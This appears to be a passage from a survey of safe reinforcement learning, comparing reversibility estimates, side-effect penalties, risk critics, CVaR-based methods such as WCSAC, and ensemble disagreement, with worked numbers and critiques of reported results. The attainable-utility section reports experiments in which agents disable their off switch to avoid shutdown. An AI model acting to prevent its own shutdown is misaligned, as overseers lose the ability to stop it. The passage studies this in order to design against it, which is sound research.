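Grinsztajn and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the policy take every action in every state with probability greater than some ρ. If an action can be undone in K steps, its score is at least ρ^K/2, because the agent will sometimes undo it by chance. This lower bound shrinks quickly as K grows. For a policy that chooses uniformly among four actions, ρ can be up to about 0.25, and an action that can be undone in three steps scores at least about 0.008. With ε-greedy selection at ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.025 and the lower bound drops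 to about 0.000008, which no trained classifier could distinguish from zero.

A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so it meets the condition in principle, but ρ can be tiny when the temperature is low. In practice, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on two milder assumptions, that the agent's policy keeps changing as it learns and that an entropy bonus keeps it from becoming too deterministic. Both hold somewhat less well under a penalised softmax. Once the penalty has made an action rare, the agent collects little new evidence about it and may never correct a wrong score.

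### A penalty on the reward

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate in two ways. The first, reversibility-aware exploration, subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a transition's estimated irreversibility exceeds a set threshold, and the penalty grows linearly above that threshold. The agent may still take an irreversible action if the reward outweighs the penalty.

In the first experiment, an agent learned Cartpole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, from the reversibility penalty alone, without the usual reward. It reached the maximum score of 200, because a pole that has tipped a long way is hard to bring back and the penalty therefore discourages letting it tip.

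The next experiment used a small world called Turf, where the agent has to reach a goal and spoils any grass it steps on. An agent trained with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, ignored the grass. With the penalty added, it kept to the stone path, although nobody had specified that grass mattered.

The hardest test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one permanently stuck. Some pushes that look irreversible can be undone. In one example, a box pushed against a wall can be brought back, but it takes at least 17 moves. On a set of 1,000 levels, an agent trained with IMPALA, a method that learns from many copies of the game at once, did visibly better with the penalty and consistently solved every level. The researchers attribute this to exploration, since an agent that gets a box stuck early wastes the rest of the episode.

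### Drawing again until the action is reversible

Their other method, reversibility-aware control, leaves the reward unchanged and filters actions as they are sampled. It samples an action from the policy, checks the action's estimated reversibility, and samples again if the estimate is below a threshold. For a softmax policy, this is equivalent to setting the rejected actions' probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. In the first example, if the rule rejected the direct route past the drop, the robot would take the detour 88% of the time and wait the other 12%. If the rule rejected all three actions, sampling would never end, so an implementation needs a fallback.

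The researchers tested this on a version of Cartpole extended from 200 steps to 50,000. They trained the reversibility estimate on the runs of a random policy, which dropped the pole after 20 steps on average. They then kept choosing actions at random but rejected those that looked hard to reverse. At suitable thresholds, this kept the pole up seemingly indefinitely. Agents trained in the usual way on the task's reward reached best scores of 1,152 with DQN, which learns action values with a neural network, and 2,801 with M-DQN, a later refinement. The result is striking, but Cartpole suits the method unusually well. The only possible failure is dropping the pole, and an action that is hard to reverse is almost the same as one that is about to make the pole fall.

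In Turf, the researchers again learned the estimate from a random policy's runs, then trained a PPO agent that resampled any action scoring below 0.2. Averaged over ten runs, the agent learned to reach the goal more slowly than plain PPO but spoiled no grass during training. The random policy had no such protection, so it spoiled grass while collecting the data, before the agent's training began. This is acceptable if the data come from a simulator or old logs, but less so if a real robot has to gather them.

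A threshold that is too low lets irreversible actions through, because a classifier trained on limited data rarely scores them at exactly zero, while one that is too high blocks moves the task requires. Fully reversible actions score only about 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 would reject most of them. If the classifier is accurate, a threshold of 0.2 rejects only actions with less than a 40% chance of being undone under the data-collecting policy. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, whose method is described next, object that a single threshold for the whole environment is too blunt and needs retuning for each task.

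### Counting returns and undoing moves

A simpler estimate comes from counting how often the agent gets back. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a table with one entry, Φ(s,a), for each state and action. After every move the program starts a countdown of K steps. If the agent returns to s in time, the outcome y is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The entry then moves a small part of the way towards the outcome:

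Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

This method subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, like the exploration method above. It also adds rollback, in which the simulator puts the agent back where it was before a move if the move turns out much worse than expected from its current value.

Sorstkins and colleagues tested this on two games small enough for a table. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid along the edge of a cliff, and stepping off costs 100 points and sends it back to the start. In Taxi, which has 500 states, an illegal pick-up or drop-off costs 10 points. These are averages per episode, over 100,000 episodes for each agent:

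| | Plain Q-learning | Penalty only | Rollback only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking: return | −399.8 | −427.5 | −174.9 | −179.8 |
| CliffWalking: falls | 2.21 | 2.38 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Taxi: return | −1,652.9 | −1,686.1 | −551.8 | −567.1 |
| Taxi: illegal actions | 110.2 | 111.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The full method cut falls by 99.8% and illegal actions by 99.9%, but the reversibility estimate contributed nothing to these reductions. On its own, the penalty did slightly worse than plain Q-learning in both games, and adding it to rollback lowered the return. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to the many harmless loops in these games, which the penalty treats as hazards.

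The gain from rollback is also smaller than it looks. In Taxi, the rollback-only agent undid 110.3 moves per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions that the plain agent took. In CliffWalking it undid 2.4 moves, against 2.2 falls for the plain agent. The published averages for the full method add up only if an undone move carries no penalty. Subtracting the 3.44 undone steps from the total of 182.89, then adding 99 points per remaining fall (0.0037 on average), gives the reported loss of 179.8. So the agents seem to have made about as many bad moves as before, and the simulator erased them. A real robot that has gone over the edge can't be restored from a saved state. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback needs a way to reset the system and that this can be difficult to provide in real systems.

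The baseline is also odd, because the plain agent took 181 steps on average to cross a grid whose shortest safe route takes 13. That looks more like an untrained agent than one trained for thousands of episodes.

### Checking estimates against a simulator

A simulator is more useful as a source of correct answers. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) introduces a "reset oracle" that saves the simulator's complete state, tries recovery routines designed for the task, records whether any of them gets back to the normal starting conditions, and then restores the saved state. The oracle was used to label 44.9 million transitions with whether recovery was possible and how many steps it took, and 28.3% were labelled irreversible. The paper describes the labels as a lower bound on irreversibility. That seems backwards, because the recovery routines may miss a way back, and the label would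 then overstate irreversibility.

Shaik and Venkataraman also found that classifiers that learn from temporal order cannot distinguish an object that has fallen out of the robot's reach from one resting safely on the table. In both cases the object lies still, so successive observations are identical and the classifier cannot order them. This would be a serious fault in an alarm that has to detect when a robot is stuck. The method in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which decides when to call a person, instead trains a classifier to judge whether the current state is irreversible. The fault matters less for an action penalty, which has to apply to the push that sends the object over the edge, because the observations before and after that push look quite different.

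Their own estimator is a learned critic that predicts the discounted probability of returning to the starting conditions under a recovery policy. It learns from the oracle's labels, so it does not depend on the order of events. They tested how well it predicted falls in a task where a robot arm pushes a cube near the edge of a table. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that the critic ranks a randomly chosen irreversible case as worse than a randomly chosen reversible one. The critic scored 0.87 in the easiest setting and between 0.976 and 0.996 in the others.

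Prediction did not help the arm, however. In a hard setting the cube left the table 95% of the time, and overriding the policy using the critic did not change that rate, because the cube was already sliding outward and the arm could not get in front of it. Even an override guided by the oracle failed equally often. In the same situation, a penalised softmax would give every action an equal irreversibility penalty, so the penalties would cancel and leave the action probabilities unchanged.

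### Measuring what else becomes unreachable

All of these measures depend on whether the agent can return to one particular state, not on how much it has destroyed on the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent that has broken one vase can't return to the earlier state, so it receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

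They begin with a graded measure of the distance to return. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x;y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90, a state 100 steps away has 0.37, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. This avoids the sharp cut-off at K, since a slightly longer way back costs slightly more.

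To capture the size of the damage, Krakovna and colleagues then compare the agent's present state with a baseline state, such as the one it would be in had it done nothing. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′;x) − R(s;x), 0)

where s is the present state, s′ is the baseline and |S| is the number of states.

A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states if everything else about it is ignored. All eight are reachable while the vases are whole. After one breaks, four of the eight are out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. After all three break, seven are out of reach, and the penalty is 0.875. Breaking three vases is therefore penalised more than breaking one, but each further vase adds only half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the last ninety would add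 almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more weight, which would help only if someone could identify those states.

In one small grid test, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. Pushing it down jams it in a corner, while pushing it to the right takes a little longer but leaves it movable. An agent penalised for being unable to return to the baseline state jammed the box. Either push leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so neither can be exactly undone and both receive the maximum penalty. An agent penalised using relative reachability pushed the box to the right, because jamming it makes many more states unreachable.

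The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In another test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take the dish off the belt, since eating it is irreversible. In a third test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so when that was the baseline, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems.

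Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation. Its exact form requires computing the reachability of every state from every other, which is about a million pairs for a thousand states, and Krakovna and colleagues say it isn't practical beyond small grid worlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it doesn't pursue, and have it learn how well it could do on each. An action's penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, ∅:

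Penalty(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

Dividing this by Σ_i Q_i(s,∅) gives a penalty of exactly 1 to an action that leaves the agent unable to pursue any of the goals. The penalty is defined for every state and action and is 0 for doing nothing, so it can replace I(s,a) in a penalised softmax directly. In the room with three vases, with one auxiliary goal for keeping each vase whole, breaking one vase has a penalty of 1/3 and breaking all three has a penalty of 1.

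Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and surprisingly, five were enough to keep the agent from causing side effects in their experiments. They argue that most goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue a few arbitrary goals usually stays able to pursue the one its designer intended. The tests used small grid worlds, and it is unclear how well the result would hold in a larger environment, where five random goals might miss most of what people care about. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight during operation.

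The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an agent about to be shut down. Disabling the off switch increases the agent's ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In an experiment of this kind by Krakovna and colleagues, with inaction as the baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. The drawback of counting gains is that the penalty also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

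Comparing one step at a time can badly underestimate delayed effects. Suppose shutdown is two steps away and the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch now and waiting one step look nearly the same, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. The simplest version of the method, which has no model of the environment, failed the off-switch test for this reason. A model can fix this by simulating both choices, with the agent doing nothing afterwards, so that their outcomes can be compared.

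### Clocks, omelettes and falls

If the state includes the time, or the charge of a battery that nobody recharges, no state ever recurs. Taken literally, the definition then gives every action, including waiting, an irreversibility of 1. Equal penalties cancel in the softmax, so the penalty term would appear to work but offer no protection. An order classifier has a similar problem, because if its inputs include the time, it can order every pair of observations correctly from that alone.

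Methods usually ignore some features of the state and check whether the agent can return to a state that matches on the rest. Choosing which features to ignore is a judgement about what matters. If vases are ignored, breaking them counts as reversible. Comparing each action with doing nothing avoids some of these choices, because the clock advances either way and only the extra battery drain counts. But doing nothing is not always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty compared with that outcome.

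Completing a task often requires an irreversible action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. In Sokoban, too, some boxes belong in places from which the player can't retrieve them. A penalty can allow such actions if the task is valuable enough. With a weight of 40, breaking the eggs becomes more likely than leaving them whole only if the omelette adds more than 40 units of task value. A rule that redraws every irreversible action would never allow the eggs to be broken. However, too large a penalty can also prevent the agent from completing the task. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which also ended the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. With a penalty weight of λ, the net reward was 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

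The opposite error occurs when an action does harm and the state then returns to what it was. In the cliff game, an agent that steps right from the starting square goes over the cliff, loses 100 points and lands back on the starting square. This is the most harmful move in the game, but its irreversibility is 0 under the definition because the agent returns within one step. Krakovna and colleagues note a related gap in relative reachability, which counts the steps needed to get back but not the losses on the way. They suggest adding those losses to the measure. In the penalised softmax, the danger term can penalise them separately.

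## Measuring how dangerous an action is

The danger term in the action score, R(s,a), measures harm, whether or not the harm can be undone. To define it, a designer has to decide which events count as failure, how far ahead to look for them, and how to turn the range of possible outcomes into one number. Different choices can reverse the ranking of two actions.

### What counts as failure

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, label some states as error states and end the run when the agent enters one. They define risk as the probability of entering an error state, as Geibel had proposed in 2001. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward can be the plant's yield, but they think it inappropriate to include an explosion that may kill people in the same number.

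Lederer, Noorani and colleagues write in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* that a cost of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise is valid in theory but hard to learn from, because it has no informative gradient. A robot one centimetre from a drop has the same cost as one ten metres away. A cost that rises towards the edge is easier to learn, but it can blur the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

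Other kinds of harm vary in amount. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the cost of a run is the number of violations, such as steps spent in a hazard zone or above a speed limit. Because a run can be slightly or extremely bad, the probability of failure doesn't fully describe it.

### How far ahead to look

Looking one step ahead can miss danger, since a move such as the earlier robot's step onto the ledge carries no immediate risk. Lederer and colleagues therefore define one-step safety more strictly. The next state must be in a set of states from which the policy can remain in the set for another step with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantees safety over K steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^K, which shrinks towards zero as K grows.

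An infinite horizon has the opposite problem. Lederer and colleagues note that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, it is generally impossible to guarantee any positive chance of staying in a bounded safe region for ever. The probability of eventual failure may then be close to 1 for every action, and penalties that are equal across actions cancel in the softmax.

A fixed horizon avoids both problems. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts the probability of staying safe for the next H steps. It learns from simulated runs in which each state is labelled by whether the run stayed safe for the next H steps. With H = 200, all failures within 200 steps count equally and later ones don't count, so H should be at least as long as a mistake takes to turn into an accident.

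### Training a risk critic

A risk critic learns the probability of failure in much the same way as Q-learning learns action values. In the notation used here, Geibel and Wysotzki update the estimate after every step by

R(s,a) ← (1 − α)·R(s,a) + α·[c + R(s′,a′)]

where α is the learning rate, c is the cost just observed, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent will take there. If the run has ended, R(s′,a′) is 0. Because a run stops at its first failure, its expected total cost is the probability of failure.

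Suppose the estimated risk of the robot's direct route is 0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the robot gets through and its next action has an estimated risk of 0.02, the new estimate for the direct route is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.047. If it falls, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145.

The learning rate has to be small when failures are rare. The detour's true risk is 0.001, but with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate would drop to almost 0 between falls and jump to about 0.1 after each one. With a penalty weight of 100, the detour's penalty would swing between about 0 and 10.

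The choice of a′ also matters. Geibel and Wysotzki use the action with the best weighted score because their agent takes that action next, but a softmax agent sometimes takes a different one. If it takes an action with a 1% risk 90% of the time and an action with a 30% risk 10% of the time, the risk of the next state is 3.9%, while a critic that uses only the best action gives 1%. The critic should therefore average over the softmax probabilities or, like Sarsa, use the action the agent samples.

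In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), a neural network learns to estimate the probability of future failure and then restricts the actions of policies learning new tasks. In simulated control problems, these policies failed substantially less often during learning than policies trained with earlier methods. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses a related method that trains the network to overestimate this probability.

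### The error that discounting causes

Most reinforcement learning software multiplies the term R(s′,a′) by a discount factor γ, which makes distant failures seem less likely than they are. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps has an estimated risk of 0.99^200, or about 13%. An action that leads to this failure would therefore get a smaller penalty than an action with a 20% chance of failing at the next step. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the estimate from 13% to about 82%.

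The lower number has a sensible interpretation. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, for a related quantity, that a discounted value equals an undiscounted value over a random horizon. Discounting with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to assuming that the run has a 1% chance of ending harmlessly at each step, so that it lasts 100 steps on average. This assumption is badly wrong if the real robot works for 10,000 steps.

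Removing the discount, however, can leave the risk estimate without a unique solution. Suppose a robot shuttles forever between two harmless rooms. Without a discount, the update requires only that the two rooms have equal risk, so setting both to 0.7 satisfies it as well as setting both to 0. With a discount, each room's risk must equal γ² times itself, so both must be 0. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) identifies this lack of a unique solution as a basic difficulty with safety critics, and warns that approximating the equations can drastically reduce a critic's accuracy.

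Geibel and Wysotzki avoid the ambiguity if every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Otherwise, they suggest keeping two estimates of the risk, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for checking the policy against the risk limit. In their test on a 6-by-6 grid, learning with either estimate gave the same final policy.

### Mean, variance, worst case or tail

When harm can vary in amount, the designer also has to decide how to summarise the possible amounts. Suppose one action always causes 1 unit of harm, and another causes 100 units with probability 1% and none otherwise. Both have an expected harm of 1 unit, so a penalty on expected harm is the same for both.

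Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the gamble, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 1% with a cost of 100 and another 4% with a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 20.

| Measure | Always costs 1 | 1% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 99 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 100 |
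| Worst case | 1 | 100 |

If the two actions have equal task values, a softmax policy with a penalty on expected cost picks the gamble half the time. Suppose the penalty is instead on the worst 5% of outcomes, with a weight of 0.1 and a temperature of 1. The penalty is then 2 for the gamble and 0.1 for the other action, so the policy picks the gamble 13% of the time.

Variance also separates these two actions, but it increases with unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. Compare an action that always costs 10 with one that costs 10 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time. The second is never worse and sometimes better, but its variance is 9 and the first one's is 0. If R is the mean plus half the variance, the first action scores 10 and the second 13.5, so the policy favours the first. CVaR at 5% is 10 for both.

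Variance is even less suitable when failure is all or nothing. An action that is sure to fail has zero variance, while one with a 10% chance of failure has a variance of 0.09. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goals.

A penalty based only on the worst case ignores probability. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, each move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, so every policy has the same worst outcome, and a worst-case penalty could not distinguish between them. A worst-case rule would also keep the robot waiting at the drop for ever, and such a rule led Gaskett's agent to jump off the cliff.

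CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. It adds little when the only harm is a single all-or-nothing failure. If failure counts as a harm of 1 and has probability p, CVaR is p/α, capped at 1. At α = 5%, routes with a 5% and a 50% chance of a fall therefore both score 1. For failures of this kind, the designer should use the probability itself.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

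*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) puts CVaR into a method closely related to the penalised softmax. It builds on soft actor-critic, which trains a neural-network policy and rewards it for entropy. A common safe version, SAC-Lagrangian, subtracts a penalty on expected cost and raises the penalty weight whenever expected cost exceeds the limit.

A policy can keep its expected cost within a limit and still exceed that limit in most runs. For example, suppose a run has two steps, and at each step moving gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while staying put gives neither. If the limit on expected cost is 1.95, a policy that moves 90% of the time satisfies it, because the expected total is 1.9 even after choosing to move at the first step. But the policy moves twice in 81% of runs, which brings the total cost to 2.

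Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, or WCSAC, trains one network to predict the mean μ of the future cost and another to predict its variance σ². It treats the cost as following a Gaussian distribution, which gives

CVaR_α = μ + σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor that multiplies σ is about 0.2 for the worst 90%, 0.8 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst tenth. Training then moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to exp((Q − κ·CVaR_α)/β). This is the penalised softmax with CVaR as the danger measure, κ as the penalty weight and β as the temperature. The weight κ increases while CVaR is above the limit and decreases while it is below.

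Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without spending time in hazard zones. Each step in a hazard cost 1 and the limit was 15. They trained each method three times and ran each resulting policy 100 times. On the version with fixed hazards, the results were:

| Method | Mean cost | Mean of worst 10% | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no safety term | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
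| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on average, but the worst tenth of its runs had a cost more than nine times the limit and accounted for nearly all of its total cost. Those runs were worse than the worst runs of the agent with no safety term. Only WCSAC trained on the worst 10% kept the cost of that tenth under 15, and it had the lowest return of the five methods. The exact figures are uncertain because each method was trained only three times.

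The Gaussian assumption is the weak part of the design. Applied to the gamble with a 1% chance of costing 100, where μ is 1 and σ is 9.95, the formula gives:

| Share of outcomes | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 2 | 8.9 |
| Worst 10% | 10 | 18.5 |
| Worst 5% | 20 | 21.5 |
| Worst 1% | 100 | 27.5 |

The estimate is too high for large shares and far too low for the rarest outcomes. It also has the same problem with unexpectedly good outcomes, since they increase σ too.

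### Critics that learn the shape of the tail

Later methods do not assume a Gaussian cost distribution. A quantile critic predicts several quantiles of the distribution and estimates CVaR by averaging the highest ones. The number of quantiles limits how rare a disaster the critic can represent. With 16 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at about the 97th percentile. The gamble has zero cost in 99% of cases, so all 16 quantiles would be 0 even if predicted exactly, and the gamble would appear safer than the action that always has a cost of 1.

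*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the tail. Under this distribution, a cost that exceeds a threshold has probability (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ) of exceeding it by more than x, where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail fades. With σ = 10 and ξ = 0.5, such a cost has a 2.8% chance of exceeding the threshold by more than 100. As ξ approaches 0, that chance falls to about 0.005%, so a small error in ξ can greatly change the estimated risk.

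Extreme costs are scarce, which makes this fit unstable. Gao and colleagues reuse extreme samples from earlier policies, reweighting them to match the current one, and train on extreme samples more often. They report competitive returns and far fewer violations during training than the baselines. However, the theorem that justifies the curve applies to high thresholds, while their method starts the tail at the average cost.

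A tail measure can also stop an agent from finding a safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests WCSAC in a maze with two paths to the goal and a cost limit of 5. The long path always has a cost of 4, while the short one has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there. WCSAC, set to judge cost by the worst 5% of outcomes, should take the long path. It did so in only six of ten training runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in three of ten when the guard appeared 10% of the time. In some runs it took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the long path's cost and so explored too little to correct the error. Their method, ORAC, explores with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, and found the long path in all ten runs in the first case and eight in the second.

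*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard safe-learning algorithms, all of which limit expected cost, on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run. Costs in the worst tenth of runs were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On the PointGoal1 task, one algorithm had a mean cost of 19, which is within the limit, but a cost of 139 in the worst tenth of its runs.

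They then tried a quantile critic that penalised each action by its predicted CVaR. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, that cost stayed between 200 and 420. The same general approach worked much better on simulated running robots with a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a method Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC, kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run for three of the four robots and in four of five runs for the fourth.

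CVaR did not explain the results on the running tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with the mean predicted cost on two of the robots, every run still met the tail limit and the returns were no lower. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also met the tail limit on those two robots when trained with a stricter limit on expected cost, though they tried this with only one training run per setting. When they retested WCSAC, it met the tail limit in every run on two of the four robots, but on one of these, the four-legged Ant, its return was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC. This comparison may be unfair to WCSAC because they gave it a fixed penalty weight instead of its usual adaptive one.

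A mismatch between training and testing may explain part of the difficulty. The critics predict discounted cost, while the test adds up the undiscounted cost of runs lasting up to 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the critics for the running robots used the same discount. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that results depend on whether the policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's runs were safe.

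Navigation can still be made safer. McCarthy and colleagues used easier versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400-step runs and a limit of 10, and averaged over the worst half or quarter of runs instead of the worst tenth. On PointGoal1, a quantile version of WCSAC reduced the average over the worst half to 8.7, compared with 25.4 for SAC-Lagrangian, with less than a 4% loss of return. When they trained it for the worst quarter, it slightly exceeded the limit, at 10.6.

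Reported averages can hide this problem. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines a quantile cost critic with a penalty weight that responds to the CVaR of recent runs, and reports the lowest cost in 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, however, its tables give mean cost, so they don't show whether the method controlled the tail of the cost distribution as intended.

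### Scoring actions by prediction error

All of these measures need a cost signal. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, proposed one that doesn't. After each step, a learning agent compares its earlier estimate with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Gehring and Precup keep a running average M(s,a) of the absolute value of this error and call −M the action's controllability. Their agent scores each action by Q − ωM, where ω is the penalty weight, and takes the highest-scoring action except for an occasional random one. They mention Boltzmann (softmax) selection as a possible route to a convergence guarantee but dismiss the approach as impractical. The score would work unchanged in a softmax.

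The first test was an 18-by-18 grid with slippery patches. An ordinary move earned −1, while leaving a slippery square earned a random amount between −12 and 10. Both rewards average −1, so an agent that considers only expected reward has no reason to avoid the patches. The size of the error provides a reason, because the reward for leaving a slippery square differs from its mean by 5.5 on average. Agents that used controllability learned faster, and their returns varied less.

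The harder test was a simulated helicopter that had to hover in random wind. It had four controls with four settings each, giving 256 actions. Gehring and Precup tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, but over 50 runs both versions with a penalty learned to stay in the air significantly faster. With ω = 50, the agent improved drastically early on but became too cautious to explore, and its final policy was suboptimal. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω over time, at least where safety is not critical.

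Prediction error is a poor measure of danger on its own. Once the agent has learned to expect a crash, the crash produces no error, so an action that always crashes can look perfectly controllable. An unexpected gain also counts as much as an unexpected loss. Gehring and Precup prefer the average absolute error to the standard deviation because outliers affect it less, but this is a drawback when disasters are rare. The gamble with a 1% chance of losing 100 has a standard deviation of 9.95 but a mean absolute deviation of 1.98. The error is also large when the agent hasn't yet learned much about an action, so M reflects both randomness in the environment and the agent's lack of knowledge.

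## Measuring disagreement about an action's effects

The disagreement term D(s,a) is the spread of several assessors' predictions for the same action. An assessor can be a trained model, a hypothesis about how the environment works, or a person. Low disagreement means high consensus, but this literature has no single established definition of consensus. It could mean that neural networks' predictions have low variance, that no plausible hypothesis predicts harm, or that human raters agree at a high rate.

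However disagreement is defined, the models being compared must predict the same quantity. If one critic predicts falls at the next step and another predicts falls within 200 steps, their predictions will differ even if both are correct.

### Where disagreement comes from

The easiest assessors to obtain are copies of one model trained differently, which together form an ensemble. The copies may start from different random values or receive the data in a different order. Ideally, they agree on actions that the data cover well and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

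Assessors can also be rival hypotheses, such as that the ledge is icy or that it is dry. Hypotheses can also differ about what counts as harm, such as whether scratching a floor does. A Bayesian program weights each hypothesis by its probability given the data so far, whereas the members of an ensemble usually count equally.

People often disagree when they compare a language model's answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put the usual agreement rate at 60% to 75%. Random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time.

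### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from chance in the world and epistemic when it comes from ignorance about the world. Gehring and Precup's prediction error mixes the two, but D should measure only epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the true risk of a fall on the robot's direct route is 5%. The outcome of one crossing (1 for a fall, 0 otherwise) then has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218, however much data the robot collects. More data does improve the estimate of the risk. After n independent crossings, its standard error is 0.218/√n, which is 2.2 percentage points after 100 crossings and 0.22 after 10,000. Models trained on separate batches of crossings would differ by about these amounts. Collecting 10,000 crossings would also involve about 500 falls, so the robot can't safely rely on more data alone to reduce its uncertainty.

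With several assessors, the two kinds of uncertainty add up exactly. If assessor i predicts a failure probability p_i and the average prediction is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i

The left side is the total variance of the outcome. The first term on the right is chance, and the second is disagreement.

Suppose five risk models assess two actions. They predict risks of 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 20% for action A, and 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 4% for action B. Both actions have an average predicted risk of 4.8%, so they have the same total variance, 0.0457. Disagreement between the models makes up 13% of that variance for A and less than 0.1% for B.

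### Turning a spread into a penalty

| Measure | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Standard deviation | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Maximum | 20% | 5% |
| Share of models above 10% | 1 in 5 | 0 in 5 |
| Share of models above 3% | 1 in 5 | 5 in 5 |

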